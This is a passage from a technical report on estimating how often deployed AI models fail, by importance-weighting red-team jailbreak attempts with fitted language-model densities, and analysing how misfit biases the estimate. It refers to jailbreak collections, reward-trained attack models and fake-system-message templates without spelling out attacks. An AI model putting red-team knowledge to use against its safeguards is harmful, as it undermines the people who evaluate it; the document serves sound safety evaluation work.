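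The default tokenization usually holds nearly all the probability. Chirkova and colleagues found that ignoring the other tokenizations changed the log-probability by less than 0.5% in most cases, and by 1% to 2% on tweets and, for one of their two models, on transcribed speech. Even these small percentages can matter, because an importance weight depends on the absolute error in the log-probability. For a prompt with a log-probability of −300 nats, an error of 0.5% is 1.5 nats, which changes the weight by a factor of 4.5, and an error of 2% is 6 nats, which changes it by a factor of about 400. The error may be larger than average for attack prompts, since they often contain odd spellings, code or a mixture of languages. Geh and colleagues found one rare word, "Hypnopaturist", for which the default tokenization held only 0.04% of the probability.

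Vieira and colleagues propose a different correction. A tokenizer always splits a typed message in the default way, so the model should give no probability to any other token sequence. Dividing every default score by Z, the total probability of all the default sequences, enforces this. To estimate Z, the analyst generates many messages from the model, converts each to text and back to tokens, and counts how many come back unchanged. Z is the same for every prompt, so it changes all the weights by the same factor. Either correction gives a proper distribution, and they nearly agree when the default tokenization has nearly all the probability. For a prompt with a word like "Hypnopaturist", they could differ by a factor of thousands, and there is no general rule for which is closer to q.

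### Settings that change the distribution

Training fits the model's distribution at temperature 1 with every token allowed, so the analyst must score prompts with the same settings. Many chat systems drop the least likely tokens at each step to make the output more coherent. If the scoring software does this too, any prompt containing a dropped token gets a probability of zero and an infinite importance weight.

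UserLM itself needed such filters to produce usable conversations. In their simulations of coding and mathematics tasks, Naous and colleagues stopped messages from starting with "I", "You" or "Here" and prevented the model from ending the conversation. They also discarded exact repeats and messages shorter than three words or longer than 25. They left the filters off when measuring perplexity. The filter on first words rules out messages such as "I forgot my password", which real people surely write.

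### The same recipe for ordinary traffic

The numerator p̂ comes from the same procedure, applied to a sample of deployment conversations. UserLM without its summaries would be a rough p̂ for the people in WildChat. In the red-teaming paper *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on real users' prompts and used it to measure how much machine-written attacks resembled ordinary messages. Their score compares perplexities, so it is not an importance weight, but their model could supply p̂ if one summed the log-probabilities instead.

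The two models must assign probabilities to the same thing. If q̂ describes whole conversations, p̂ must too, and both need the same rule for where a message ends. Both should receive text cleaned in the same way, with no summaries or labels given to only one of them. If an analyst scores the full text of a long conversation with one model and a shortened version with the other, the two probabilities will be for different events. This is a risk with UserLM, whose training examples stopped at 2,048 tokens. A shared tokenizer is useful because the errors from ignoring other tokenizations then partly cancel.

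Starting both models from the same base model may cancel other errors. If both underestimate the log-probability of a Zulu prompt by 5 nats because the base model was trained on little Zulu text, the weight is unaffected. It is unclear how often the errors match this closely, since fine-tuning on different data could correct the error in one model and not the other.

The traffic also has to be recent and come from the right product. Suh and colleagues' training data came from conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. To test whether their trained assistants also worked with other users, they fitted a second user model to data from different dates and different assistants. A developer estimating a failure frequency for next month's users may have to refit p̂ in the same way.

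### What held-out loss can measure

The standard test of a fit is its held-out loss, the average of −log q̂(x) over attacks by people who were not in the training set. Vieira and colleagues give the identity that explains what it measures:

held-out loss = H(q) + KL(q‖q̂)

H(q) is the entropy of q, the average of −log q(x) over the red team's prompts. Even a perfect model would have this much loss, because people are partly unpredictable. Nobody knows H(q) for a red team, since calculating it would require q itself, so an analyst can't judge the fit from the loss alone. A loss of 150 nats per prompt could mean 148 nats of entropy and a KL divergence of 2, which is a good fit, or 100 nats of entropy and a divergence of 50, which is a fit too poor to use.

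Comparing two models is easier. The entropy is the same for both on the same held-out attacks, so the gap between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences. The two versions of UserLM use the same tokenizer, and on unseen WildChat users, without summaries, the smaller had a perplexity of 8.30 and the larger 5.60. That is a gap of 0.39 nats per token, or about 20 nats for a 50-token message. KL divergence can't be negative, so the smaller model must be off by at least that much on average. The comparison puts no upper limit on the larger model's misfit. If a third model's loss were another 5 nats lower, the larger UserLM would have to be off by at least 5 nats. However many models the analyst compares this way, the gaps don't show how far the best one is from q.

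Loss per token is comparable only between models that share a tokenizer, because a tokenizer that cuts text into more pieces spreads the same loss over more tokens. If the tokenizers differ, the comparison should use loss per message, corrected for the other ways each tokenizer could split the same message. Loss per message is also the better number to watch during training. An improvement of 0.02 nats per token looks negligible, but for 80-token attacks it adds up to 1.6 nats per prompt, which changes the typical weight by a factor of 5.

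### When only the successful attacks are on record

Bug bounties and jailbreak collections often keep only the attacks that worked. With fresh grades such a list can be enough, as the three-prompt example showed, but the density must then describe the successes. If s is the share of all attacks that succeeded, that density is

q_S(x) = q(x) f(x)/s

With m successful attacks, the estimator is

F̂ = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q_S(xᵢ)

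and q_S cancels just as q did. The mistake to avoid is dividing by the number of attempts, which an analyst might do because the original formula has all n attacks in the denominator.

Suppose a red team made 10,000 attempts, 500 of them worked, and the true failure frequency is 1 in 10,000. If the density is fitted only to the successes, their weighted grades add up to 0.05 on average. Dividing by 500 gives the correct frequency, while dividing by 10,000 gives 1 in 200,000, which is 20 times too low. The estimate can also be too high if the density describes all the attacks but the average covers only the successes.

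| Density fitted to | Total divided by | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 attacks | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (correct) |
| All 10,000 attacks | 500 | 1 in 500 |
| The 500 successes | 500 | 1 in 10,000 (correct) |
| The 500 successes | 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

An analyst with complete records could still choose to fit the language model only to the successful attacks. Training would then concentrate on the region where the density matters, instead of mostly on failed attacks. The drawback is less data, about 62,000 texts instead of 1.8 million in the 2025 agent contest. A list of successes also becomes less useful when the target model is replaced, because it omits every attack that the old model resisted, including any that would work on the new one.

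### Attackers trained to succeed

Fitting a model to the red team's prompts by likelihood is a better way to get q̂ than borrowing an existing attack model, such as *GPT-Red*'s. Likelihood fitting raises a prompt's probability according to how often people wrote it, whether or not it worked. Existing attack models are trained with a reward for breaking the target, so a high success rate is no evidence that their probabilities match a human red team's.

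The size of the distortion can be calculated in an idealized case. Many reward methods include a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. If training reached its optimum, the result would be

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the average reward for prompt x. Take β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for each success. A prompt that works 90% of the time then gains a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, over one that works 10% of the time. Suppose π₀ had been a perfect fit to the human attacks. Using π in its place would make the most effective attacks look far more common in red-teaming than they were, so their failures would get too little weight and the estimated failure frequency would be too low. The model's probabilities are still correct for prompts that it writes itself, but they are the wrong ones for prompts written by people.

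Rewarding a model for sounding human does not solve this. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) fitted a user model to WildChat by likelihood, then trained it further with rewards for conveying the user's goal and for fooling a classifier trying to distinguish its messages from real ones. The further training raised the share of its conversations that were both natural enough and faithful to the assigned task from 27.8% to 46.2%. But when they trained a fresh classifier on each version's output, the average probability it gave to the simulated conversations being real fell from 25.3% to 9.4%. A second classifier, trained on many simulators at once, also rated the model as less human after the further training, while a commercial AI-text detector rated it as more human.

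The fresh classifier is the most relevant of the three for a density because it looks for any difference between that one model and real users. If a model matched the users exactly, such a classifier could only guess, and the average would be 50%. The version fitted by likelihood alone was also well short of 50%, but closer.

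## Using an untuned base model's likelihood instead

The base-model version of the method suits analysts who have only a list of jailbreaks and no record of the exercise behind it. It also avoids one hazard of fine-tuning, because a model can't have memorized attacks that it never trained on. (This protection is weaker for attacks already on the web. Anthropic's transcripts have been public for years, and newer base models may have had them in their training data.)

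*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) is a precedent for using likelihood this way. It trains a model to find prompts that produce a chosen response, using a language model's likelihood as the prior over prompts. The prior keeps the search on fluent text, which only requires scoring natural prompts above gibberish. Importance weighting needs more accurate likelihoods because each weight depends on the size of the probability.

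### What the number means

Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of its training text, which *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls the source distribution. Estimating a different distribution from the same data requires knowing how the two are related. In the paper's example, a model completing a sentence about the toss of a biased coin follows how often people write "heads", which may differ from how often the coin lands that way. Similarly, a base model's probability for an attack reflects how often such text appears in web pages, books and code. Nobody knows how that frequency relates to how often a red-teamer types the attack.

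The probability also depends on what comes before the prompt. With nothing before it, a base model scores the prompt as the opening of a document. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) includes the end token in a text's probability, but in a base model that token marks the end of a whole document. Few documents end after "How to pick locks", though many chat messages do. An analyst can get closer to the probability that a user sends exactly this message by writing "User:" before the prompt and scoring the line break and "Assistant:" label after it as the ending.

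Even with the right ending, the score mixes how common a message is with how people word it. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", probably because people mostly write about one moon. A base model can get both parts wrong for an attack. The message may be rarer in general text than in the exercise, as with the bank robberies that Anthropic's instructions suggested. A jailbreak written as a fake system message may also use wording that is rare on the web but popular among attackers.

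### Constant errors and errors of shape

Some of this error doesn't affect the self-normalized estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights. Suppose a base model gives attacks far too little probability overall but gets their relative frequencies exactly right. In the three-prompt example, its probabilities might be 0.00002, 0.00005 and 0.00003 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a misfit of 9.2 nats on every prompt. The plain estimator then gives an impossible failure frequency of 2,000%, but the self-normalized one still gives the correct 0.2% because the common factor of 10,000 cancels.

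Now suppose the model's probability for C is too low by another factor of ten. This is an error of shape because it affects only C, so normalizing does not remove it. Failures on C get ten times the weight they should, and the self-normalized estimate rises to 1.1%.

Normalizing also works only if the red team wrote some ordinary prompts. If nobody on the red team writes A, the sum of the weights covers only B and C, and the estimate converges to 18%, the failure rate among the 1.1% of users who send B or C. An analyst who knew the 1.1% from traffic could multiply by it and recover the 0.2% rate among all users.

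Even if a base model's error per token is constant, its total error grows with prompt length, which distorts the relative likelihoods of short and long prompts. If the model loses 0.1 nats on every token, it is off by 2 nats on a 20-token prompt and 20 nats on a 200-token one. Normalizing applies the same correction to every prompt, so it can't remove both errors.

### How badly a base model can fit ordinary users

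No published figures compare a base model with one fitted to red-team attacks, but Naous and colleagues made the same comparison for a model fitted to ordinary users' messages. The table gives each model's perplexity on human messages when it isn't given a summary of what the user wanted. Lower is better.

| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1b-Base | 37.68 | 84.00 |
| Llama3-8b-Base | 98.29 | 89.98 |
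| UserLM-1b | 8.30 | 18.58 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.60 | 14.92 |

UserLM-8b is Llama3-8b-Base fine-tuned on WildChat. The gap in log-likelihood between the two models on WildChat is ln(98.29/5.60), or about 2.87 nats per token. Over a 50-token message, this is about 143 nats, a factor of roughly 10⁶² in likelihood. On PRISM, which neither model trained on as user data, the gap is 1.80 nats per token, or 90 nats over 50 tokens.

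The gap in loss between the base model and UserLM-8b, 2.87 nats per token, equals the gap between their KL divergences from WildChat's users. The base model's own divergence is larger than that, because UserLM-8b is not a perfect fit either. An AI-text detector rated UserLM-8b's opening messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, against 90% for real ones. Gul and colleagues also list common errors in user models fitted this way, such as switching to the assistant's role partway through a message.

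Most of a gap this large probably varies between messages rather than being a constant offset. Even if the base model lost exactly 2.87 nats on every token, its misfit would be 57 nats larger on a 60-token message than on a 40-token one.

This result comes from ordinary users' messages, so the gap for attackers could be larger or smaller. Many of Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote plain English questions, which resemble text on the web. But some reused one template hundreds of times, and a fitted model would learn from the transcripts how popular that template was in the exercise, while a base model could not.

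### The effect of formatting

In the table, the 8-billion-parameter base model predicted text worse than the 1-billion-parameter one, and on WildChat its loss was almost 1 nat per token higher. This is odd because larger models usually predict text better, as the larger of the two UserLMs did. It suggests that something about the way the larger base model received the text hurt its score.

One possible cause is the chat format. The software company Unsloth reported in *Finetune Llama 3* (2024) that the base version of Llama 3 has untrained tokens, including those that mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. If Naous and colleagues formatted the conversations with these tokens, the base model would have had no usable signal that a user was about to write. But they don't state which format they used for the base models, and the explanation works only if the smaller model did not have the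 same problem.

Kang and colleagues got a much lower perplexity, 4.33, with Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version of the same base model. They wrote each WildChat conversation as plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels and had the model predict the last user message. This perplexity is not directly comparable with 98.29, because they left out opening messages and toxic conversations, and earlier turns often make a later message easier to predict. But the difference is 3.1 nats per token, so format and context probably account for much of the 143-nat gap.

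The lower bound still holds for the density that Naous and colleagues scored, but not for every density a base model can give, because each format and context defines a different q̂. An analyst who reports a base-model likelihood should therefore also report the exact text that preceded the prompt.

Many attacks consist of only an opening message, which is probably the hardest case for an untuned base model because there is no earlier conversation to condition on. When Naous and colleagues tested models on PRISM, the assistants and another fitted user model fell furthest behind the UserLMs on the first message.

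Plain formatting did not make the fit exact either. If a model matched its users perfectly, its messages and theirs would have the same average perplexity. For Llama-3.1-8B on WildChat, Kang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.17 on the model's own messages and 4.33 on the human ones.

Other base models did well on a different measure, MAUVE, which compares human and generated messages as groups. MAUVE sorts the messages into clusters by meaning and style and checks whether both kinds fall into the same clusters. Most of the base models scored about 0.97 out of 1 on WildChat. But with the default settings and 1,024 messages of each kind, there are only about 100 clusters, so a high score is evidence that a model produces roughly the right mix of messages, not that it gives any particular message the right probability.

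### Describing the exercise or showing it examples

An analyst can try to move the base model's distribution toward the red team's by adding context, most simply a description such as "A paid tester trying to make an AI assistant misbehave wrote the following message:". *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026) does something similar with essays by learners of English. For each possible first language, it places a sentence naming that language before the essay and adds up the log-probabilities of the essay's tokens only. It then picks the language with the highest total.

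A short, specific description can help a lot. When Naous and colleagues gave Llama3-8b-Base a summary of each user's goal, its perplexity on WildChat fell from 98.29 to 48.13, a gain of 0.71 nats per token in log-likelihood. But those summaries came from the conversations themselves. A description of a whole red-teaming exercise contains much less information about any one attack, so it would probably help less.

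Descriptions also leave out habits that nobody thought to mention. Tennenholtz and colleagues compared simulated WildChat conversations with real ones, which averaged 4.31 turns. Simulators prompted with a persona and a goal averaged 7.85 turns, and those prompted with a scenario averaged 8.62. Adding a length constraint to the scenario reduced the average to 4.45, but the messages were still too short, at 92 words per turn instead of 113. For an attack that takes several turns, errors like these would affect q̂ because it depends on the probability that the attacker continues.

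Sample attacks should work better than a description because they directly show the model the length and tone of the red team's prompts and the team's favorite templates. But the method then loses part of its appeal because the analyst needs some attack data. The samples must not include the attack being scored or, if the density is meant to cover new people, anything else by that attack's author.

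The choice of samples changes the score, so using several sets is better. The analyst should average the probabilities from the sets, not their logarithms, because averaged probabilities still add up to 1 over all possible prompts, while averaging the logarithms generally gives probabilities that add up to less than 1.

### Mixtures of personas

The mixture over speakers that Kang and colleagues describe offers a more systematic way to choose the context. Its formula is

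p*(u | c) = ∫ p*(u | c, z) p*(z | c) dz

Here u is the next message, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's identity and state of mind. A base model that fits human text well approximates this mixture without representing z explicitly. However, its proportions of speakers reflect who wrote its training data rather than whom the organizers recruited for the red team.

Samples of one person's writing can narrow the mixture to people who write like that. Kang and colleagues call this binding, and they warn that a short list of traits can't do the same job because it fits too many different people. Their method was designed for simulating people, but it suggests a way to build q̂ from a red team's records:

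q̂(x) = Σ πₐ b(x | sₐ)

where πₐ is participant a's share of the attacks, sₐ is a sample of that person's other attacks, and b is the base model's probability. The participants' shares replace the proportions in the training data. This is the same sum over attackers that defines q, with the base model estimating what each person might have written.

The sum stays high as long as at least one person's samples fit the prompt well. With 324 equally active participants, as many as in Anthropic's exercise, log q̂(x) is at most ln 324, or 5.8 nats, below the best individual score. However, each prompt has to be scored separately for every participant, so scoring Anthropic's 38,961 attacks would take about 12.6 million runs of the model.

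Nobody appears to have tested such a mixture on red-team attacks. Kang and colleagues used five collections of English dialogue, and removing toxic conversations from WildChat took out the text most similar to attacks. They also found that base models have trouble behaving as if they lacked knowledge. A base model might therefore assign too low a probability to a clumsy or mistaken attack by someone who knows little about the subject.

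In their most accurate simulators, called tandem models, a base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant picks one. The base model's probability for a message is therefore not the probability that the whole system produces it, so these simulators would not supply a density.

### Whether a base model suits p better than q

A base model's distribution is probably closer to the deployment distribution than to the red team's. Ordinary users are numerous and varied, like the people who wrote its training data, while a red team is a small group with unusual instructions and incentives. This is inferred from where the data comes from, and no experiment has measured both distances. A developer can fit a model to its own traffic, so it would have little use for an untuned p̂, but outside researchers have more reason to try one.

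Using the same base likelihood for both p and q makes the ratio p̂(x)/q̂(x) equal to 1 for every prompt, so the estimate is just the raw attack success rate. In the three-prompt example, that is 35% instead of 0.2%.

Fitting only one of the two densities can be even worse. If users and red-teamers were equally likely to write a typical 50-token WildChat message, its true weight would be 1. With UserLM-8b as p̂ and Llama3-8b-Base as q̂, scored as Naous and colleagues scored them, the computed weight would be around 10⁶². Swapping the two models would make it about 10⁻⁶². An analyst who fits one density should therefore also fit the other.

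A compromise is to use one base model with two contexts, one describing ordinary users and the other describing the red team. The weight is then

b(x | users)/b(x | red team)

Errors common to both contexts cancel, as they can between two models fitted from the same base. The essay study compares possible first languages in the same way, but it only has to find the highest score, so it can succeed even if the differences between scores are much too small. An importance weight depends on the size of the difference, so the same error would make the weight wrong.

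Suppose the two descriptions shift the log-probabilities in the right direction but only half as far as they should, so every weight is the square root of its correct value. In the three-prompt example, the weights for B and C become 0.14 and 0.058 instead of 0.020 and 0.0033. The plain estimate is then 2.4%, which is closer to the truth than the raw 35% but still 12 times too high.

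## How errors in the fitted density bias the failure frequency

Suppose an analyst fits q̂ to one set of attacks and uses it to weight a separate set from the same red team, and suppose for now that the deployment probabilities p are exact. The red team writes prompt x with probability q(x), so the expected estimate is

E[F̂] = Σ q(x) · f(x) p(x)/q̂(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) · q(x)/q̂(x)

If q̂ equals q, the last ratio is 1 everywhere and the sum is F. Otherwise each failure counts q/q̂ times as much as it should. Dividing by F gives the overall error as a single number, the bias factor:

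E[F̂]/F = Σ φ(x) q(x)/q̂(x), where φ(x) = p(x) f(x)/F

Here φ is the distribution of deployment failures over prompts, so φ(x) is the probability that prompt x caused a randomly chosen failure. The bias factor is the average of q/q̂ over these failures. Collecting more attacks brings the estimate closer to the biased value but does not change the bias factor.

The same result exists in off-policy evaluation, which predicts how well one decision rule would perform from records of decisions made under another, such as how a new treatment plan would do given what doctors chose in the past. The probabilities of the doctors' choices are also unknown, so analysts often fit a model of them. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) derives the exact bias that errors in the fitted model cause. It is the average of f(1 − q/q̂) over the cases that the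 new rule would produce, where f is the outcome and q/q̂ is the ratio of true to fitted probability. In this report's notation, that average is the difference between F and the expected estimate.

In the three-prompt example, suppose the language model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Prompt | True q | Fitted q̂ | q/q̂ | True contribution to F | Expected contribution to F̂ |
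|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The expected estimate is 0.4%, double the true 0.2%. B and C each cause half of the failures in deployment, so the bias factor is the average of 1 and 3. The error on A has no effect because A never causes a failure.

The derivation treats q̂ as fixed while the attacks vary, so q̂ must be fitted to separate data. A model assigns too much probability to the attacks it was trained on, which makes their weights too small. Farajtabar and colleagues therefore specify a separate dataset for the fit. However, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that reusing the same data often lowers the total error.

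*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) deals with a similarly named but easier problem, in which a program fits a density and then draws its own samples from it. The fitted density is the true sampling density by construction, so a poor fit doesn't bias the plain estimator. This result doesn't carry over to human attackers, because they don't draw their prompts from q̂.

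### Whether the estimate comes out too high or too low

The fitted language model assigns human attacks too low a log-probability on average, since the KL divergence can't be negative. It gives some probability to text that no red-teamer would write, which leaves less for the text they do write. The weights divide by the model's probability, so underestimates make the weights too large, and the estimated failure frequency may be too high.

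A positive KL divergence doesn't imply that the estimate is too high, because the divergence averages over everything the red team writes, while the bias factor averages only over failures in deployment. Suppose the fitted probabilities of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.05 nats, so the model still scores the red team's prompts too low on average. But the low score is on A, where it doesn't affect the estimate, and C's score is too high, so the expected estimate is 0.175%, which is below the true value.

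The possible errors in the two directions are not equally large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any q̂ whose probabilities add up to 1 has

bias factor ≥ (Σ √(φ(x) q(x)))²

The right-hand side measures how much the red team's prompts overlap with the prompts that cause failures in deployment. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In the three-prompt example it is 0.79, so no fitted density could bring the expected estimate below about 0.16%. The expected estimate has no similar upper limit, and a density that gave C a probability of 0.001 would raise it to about 30%. With a real red team, the lower limit is probably close to zero, because attackers spend most of their time on prompts that ordinary users seldom send.

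Errors in the log density push the estimate up even when they average zero. Suppose the misfit is +1 nat on half of the deployment failures and −1 nat on the other half. The first half count 2.72 times as much as they should and the second half 0.37 times, so the bias factor is the average of the two, 1.54. If the misfit on deployment failures instead has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the bias factor is exp(s²/2).

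Assuming a mean misfit of zero may understate the bias. Because q̂ sums to at most 1, the average of q̂/q over the red team's own prompts must also be at most 1. If the misfit on those prompts is normal with standard deviation s, its mean must therefore be at least s²/2. If the misfit on deployment failures has the same distribution, the bias factor is at least exp(s²).

| Standard deviation of misfit | Bias factor if misfit averages zero on failures | Minimum bias factor if failures are like other red-team prompts |
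|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 nats | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 nats | 90 | 8,100 |

These factors are averages over many repetitions of the exercise, and the error in a single exercise will often be smaller. Half of the factor of 90 comes from failures with a misfit above 9 nats, which make up about one failure in 740. If those are as rare among the red team's failures, a team that found 200 failures would probably have found none of them. Its estimate would then usually be too high by a factor of less than 90, and the team could not tell from the spread of its weights how much worse another run could be.

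### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The self-normalized estimator removes a constant error but not an error of shape. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2016) describe it as a ratio of two estimators, and the misfit affects both of them. As the number of attacks grows, the estimate approaches

F × (average of q/q̂ over deployment failures)/(average of q/q̂ over all deployment prompts)

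Normalizing therefore improves the estimate if the model's errors on failures and on ordinary traffic are in the same direction, and worsens it if they are in opposite directions.

The fitted probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 are too high for A and too low for C. The mean weight should be 1, but it is 0.989 × 0.5 + 0.010 × 1 + 0.001 × 3, or about 0.51. Dividing the plain estimate of 0.4% by 0.51 gives about 0.79%, nearly four times the true value.

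This pattern of errors seems plausible for a real language model. Pretraining text contains many everyday requests like A but may contain almost nothing like the jailbreak C. However, nobody has compared the two errors on red-team data, and a model fitted closely to attack transcripts could have the opposite pattern.

Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, prefer normalized weights for a different reason. When the fitted probabilities are wrong, the weights can add up to almost anything, but a normalized estimate always stays between the smallest and largest outcomes in the data. For a failure frequency, this rules out estimates above 100%, but it helps little when the true value is one in 100,000.

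The mean weight can also serve as a test of the fit. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) uses it on records of online advertising, where a mean different from 1 is a sign that some of the recorded probabilities are wrong. In the example, the mean of 0.51 would correctly indicate a problem, though dividing by it is the wrong way to fix it. The test can miss a serious error because nearly all deployment traffic is A, so the mean weight mostly tests the fit on A. If the fitted probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the mean weight is 0.999, yet the plain estimate is 0.37%.

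### Small errors on many tokens

A language model multiplies token probabilities to score a prompt, so its errors multiply too. Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, worked out how far this can go for a sequence of decisions, and their bound applies to text if each token counts as one decision. Suppose the fitted probability of every token is within a relative error δ of the true one, so that it lies between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times the correct value. After T tokens,

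(1/(1 + δ))^T ≤ q(x)/q̂(x) ≤ (1/(1 − δ))^T

The bias factor is an average of such ratios, so if every failing prompt has T tokens, it lies in the same range.

| Relative error per token | Range of bias factor, 50 tokens | Range of bias factor, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61 to 1.65 | 0.14 to 7.5 |
| 5% | 0.087 to 13 | 0.00006 to 29,000 |

A model with a 5% error gives a word a probability of 0.19 when the correct value is 0.20. Most tests of a language model would not detect this. For comparison, the two versions of UserLM differ by an average of 0.39 nats per token, so the smaller one gives a typical token a probability about a third lower than the larger one does.

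Liu and colleagues also give an example of exponential growth. Someone chooses left or right at random at each of H steps, and only the path that goes left every time earns a reward of 1. The rule under evaluation always goes left, so its true value is 1. The fitted model gives "left" a probability of ½ − δ/2 instead of ½ at every step along that path. The expected estimate is then (1 − δ)^−H, which grows exponentially with H.

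The equivalent in red-teaming is a single 50-token jailbreak that causes every failure in deployment, and a fitted model that underestimates the probability of each of its tokens by 5%. The estimated failure frequency would be 13 times too high. This is an extreme case, but a red team's favorite template could come close to it if users were also copying that template from the web.

The bound is much too loose if the errors on different tokens are independent. Errors of 5% with random signs mostly cancel over 50 tokens, leaving a misfit with a standard deviation of about 0.35 nats. By the formula for normal errors, the bias factor is then only about 1.06. The misfit grows faster with length if the errors within a prompt have the same sign, as they often will, at least in part. A model that has not yet adapted to an attacker's style or language will underestimate the probability of one token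 after another until it has processed enough of the text.

Liu and colleagues simulated an agent that moved around a map for 15 steps, choosing among five moves at each step. They fitted the probabilities of its choices to recorded runs and varied the quality of the fit. An average absolute error as small as 0.06 in the fitted probabilities could make the estimate wrong by more than 50%. If all five moves were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.2, and an error of 0.06 would be 30% of that. Absolute errors are a poor guide for text, because the true probability of a token is often far below 0.06.

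The bias also depends on how much the distribution of the red team's prompts differs from that of ordinary users' prompts. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) derives a bound on the small-sample bias. The bound contains a factor C^(2T), where T is the number of steps, and C equals 1 only if the recorded decisions follow the rule under evaluation. By analogy, the bound would be largest for long prompts from a red team that writes very differently from ordinary users.

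### Failures that no red-teamer could find

If the red team could never write a certain prompt, q is zero for that prompt, and so is q/q̂. Failures on it add nothing to the expected estimate, whatever probability the language model assigns to the prompt.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied the same problem in systems such as movie recommenders, which may never show most of their catalog. They proved that the bias is minus the expected reward on the options the old system never chose, which they call "blind spots". For a red team with a perfectly known q, the estimate is therefore too low by exactly the failure frequency contributed by prompts the team could never write. Sachdeva and colleagues stress that this error is bias, not noise, so common remedies for noisy weights, such as capping the largest ones, can't correct it.

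A fitted density makes the gap harder to see. With the true q, an analyst could look up a suspicious prompt from ordinary traffic, find a probability of zero and conclude that the red team had not covered it. A language model gives every text some probability, so every prompt has a finite weight and appears to be one the red team could have written. Suppose nobody on the red team thinks of C, and the true probabilities of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.8 and 0. A model might still give C a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.7, perhaps because its pretraining data included jailbreaks like C. The model then implies that one attack in ten should use C, although none do. The expected estimate is 0.11%, a little over half the true value.

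Something similar happens if the red team could write C but almost never does. Let q(C) be 0.0001 and q̂(C) be 0.01. The correct weight is 10, so if the exact probabilities were used, the estimate would jump whenever a small exercise happened to include C, which would be rare. The fitted weight is only 0.1, which removes the jumps but also reduces C's expected contribution to 1% of its correct value. An analyst could mistake the steadier estimate for a better one.

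Blind spots also distort comparisons between models. In one of Sachdeva and colleagues' examples, all rewards lie between −1 and 0, and a learning algorithm may choose a policy that averages −0.7 over one that averages −0.1, even with unlimited data. This can happen if the old system never tried at least 60% of what the worse policy does, because untried choices count as zero, the best possible reward. A red team can cause the same mistake. Suppose one model refuses B but fails on C, while another fails on B as before but refuses C, and each has a failure frequency of 0.1%. If nobody on the red team writes C, the estimate for the first model is zero.

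Sachdeva and colleagues measure a blind spot by the share of the new policy's choices that fall inside it. The equivalent here is the share u of ordinary traffic that the red team could never have written. Since f is at most 1, failures on those prompts can add at most u to the failure frequency. With exact probabilities, an analyst could estimate u from the weights, because their mean would approach 1 − u instead of 1 as the sample grows. With a fitted density, errors in the fit also change the mean. A mean of 0.9 could come from missing coverage, from assigning too much probability to ordinary prompts, or from both.

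Two of their repairs have counterparts in red-teaming. The analyst could restrict the claim to prompts that the red team might have written, or guess a failure probability for all the others. Both require knowing which prompts the red team might have written, and q̂ does not supply this information.

### Errors in the traffic model

So far p has been exact, but in practice it comes from a second language model, p̂. The expected estimate then becomes

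E[F̂] = F × Σ φ(x) · (q(x)/q̂(x)) · (p̂(x)/p(x))

The error in the log of a prompt's weight, in nats, is the misfit of the attack model minus the misfit of the traffic model, or log(q/q̂) − log(p/p̂). The two misfits cancel if both models give the prompt too low a probability by the same factor, but they add up if one model's probability is too low and the other's is too high.

With a perfect q̂, the expected estimate is Σ p̂(x) f(x), which is the failure frequency if users' prompts followed the traffic model p̂ exactly. Errors in p̂ alone therefore cannot push the expected estimate above 100%, as errors in q̂ can, but they can make it badly wrong for rare failures. If p̂ gives C a tenth of its true probability, the expected estimate falls from 0.2% to 0.11%.

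Errors in the two models can cancel, so improving only one of them may make the estimate worse. Suppose both models score C too low by a factor of three but score B correctly. The weight for C is then correct, and so is the expected estimate. The analyst then fine-tunes the attack model on more transcripts until it scores C correctly. The traffic model's score for C is still too low, so C gets a third of its correct weight and the estimate drops to 0.13%.

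This could easily happen in practice, because attack transcripts contain many jailbreaks and a sample of ordinary traffic may contain hardly any. Training would then correct the attack model's scores for jailbreaks more than the traffic model's. The remaining error would make the estimated failure frequency too low, whereas low scores in q̂ alone make it too high.

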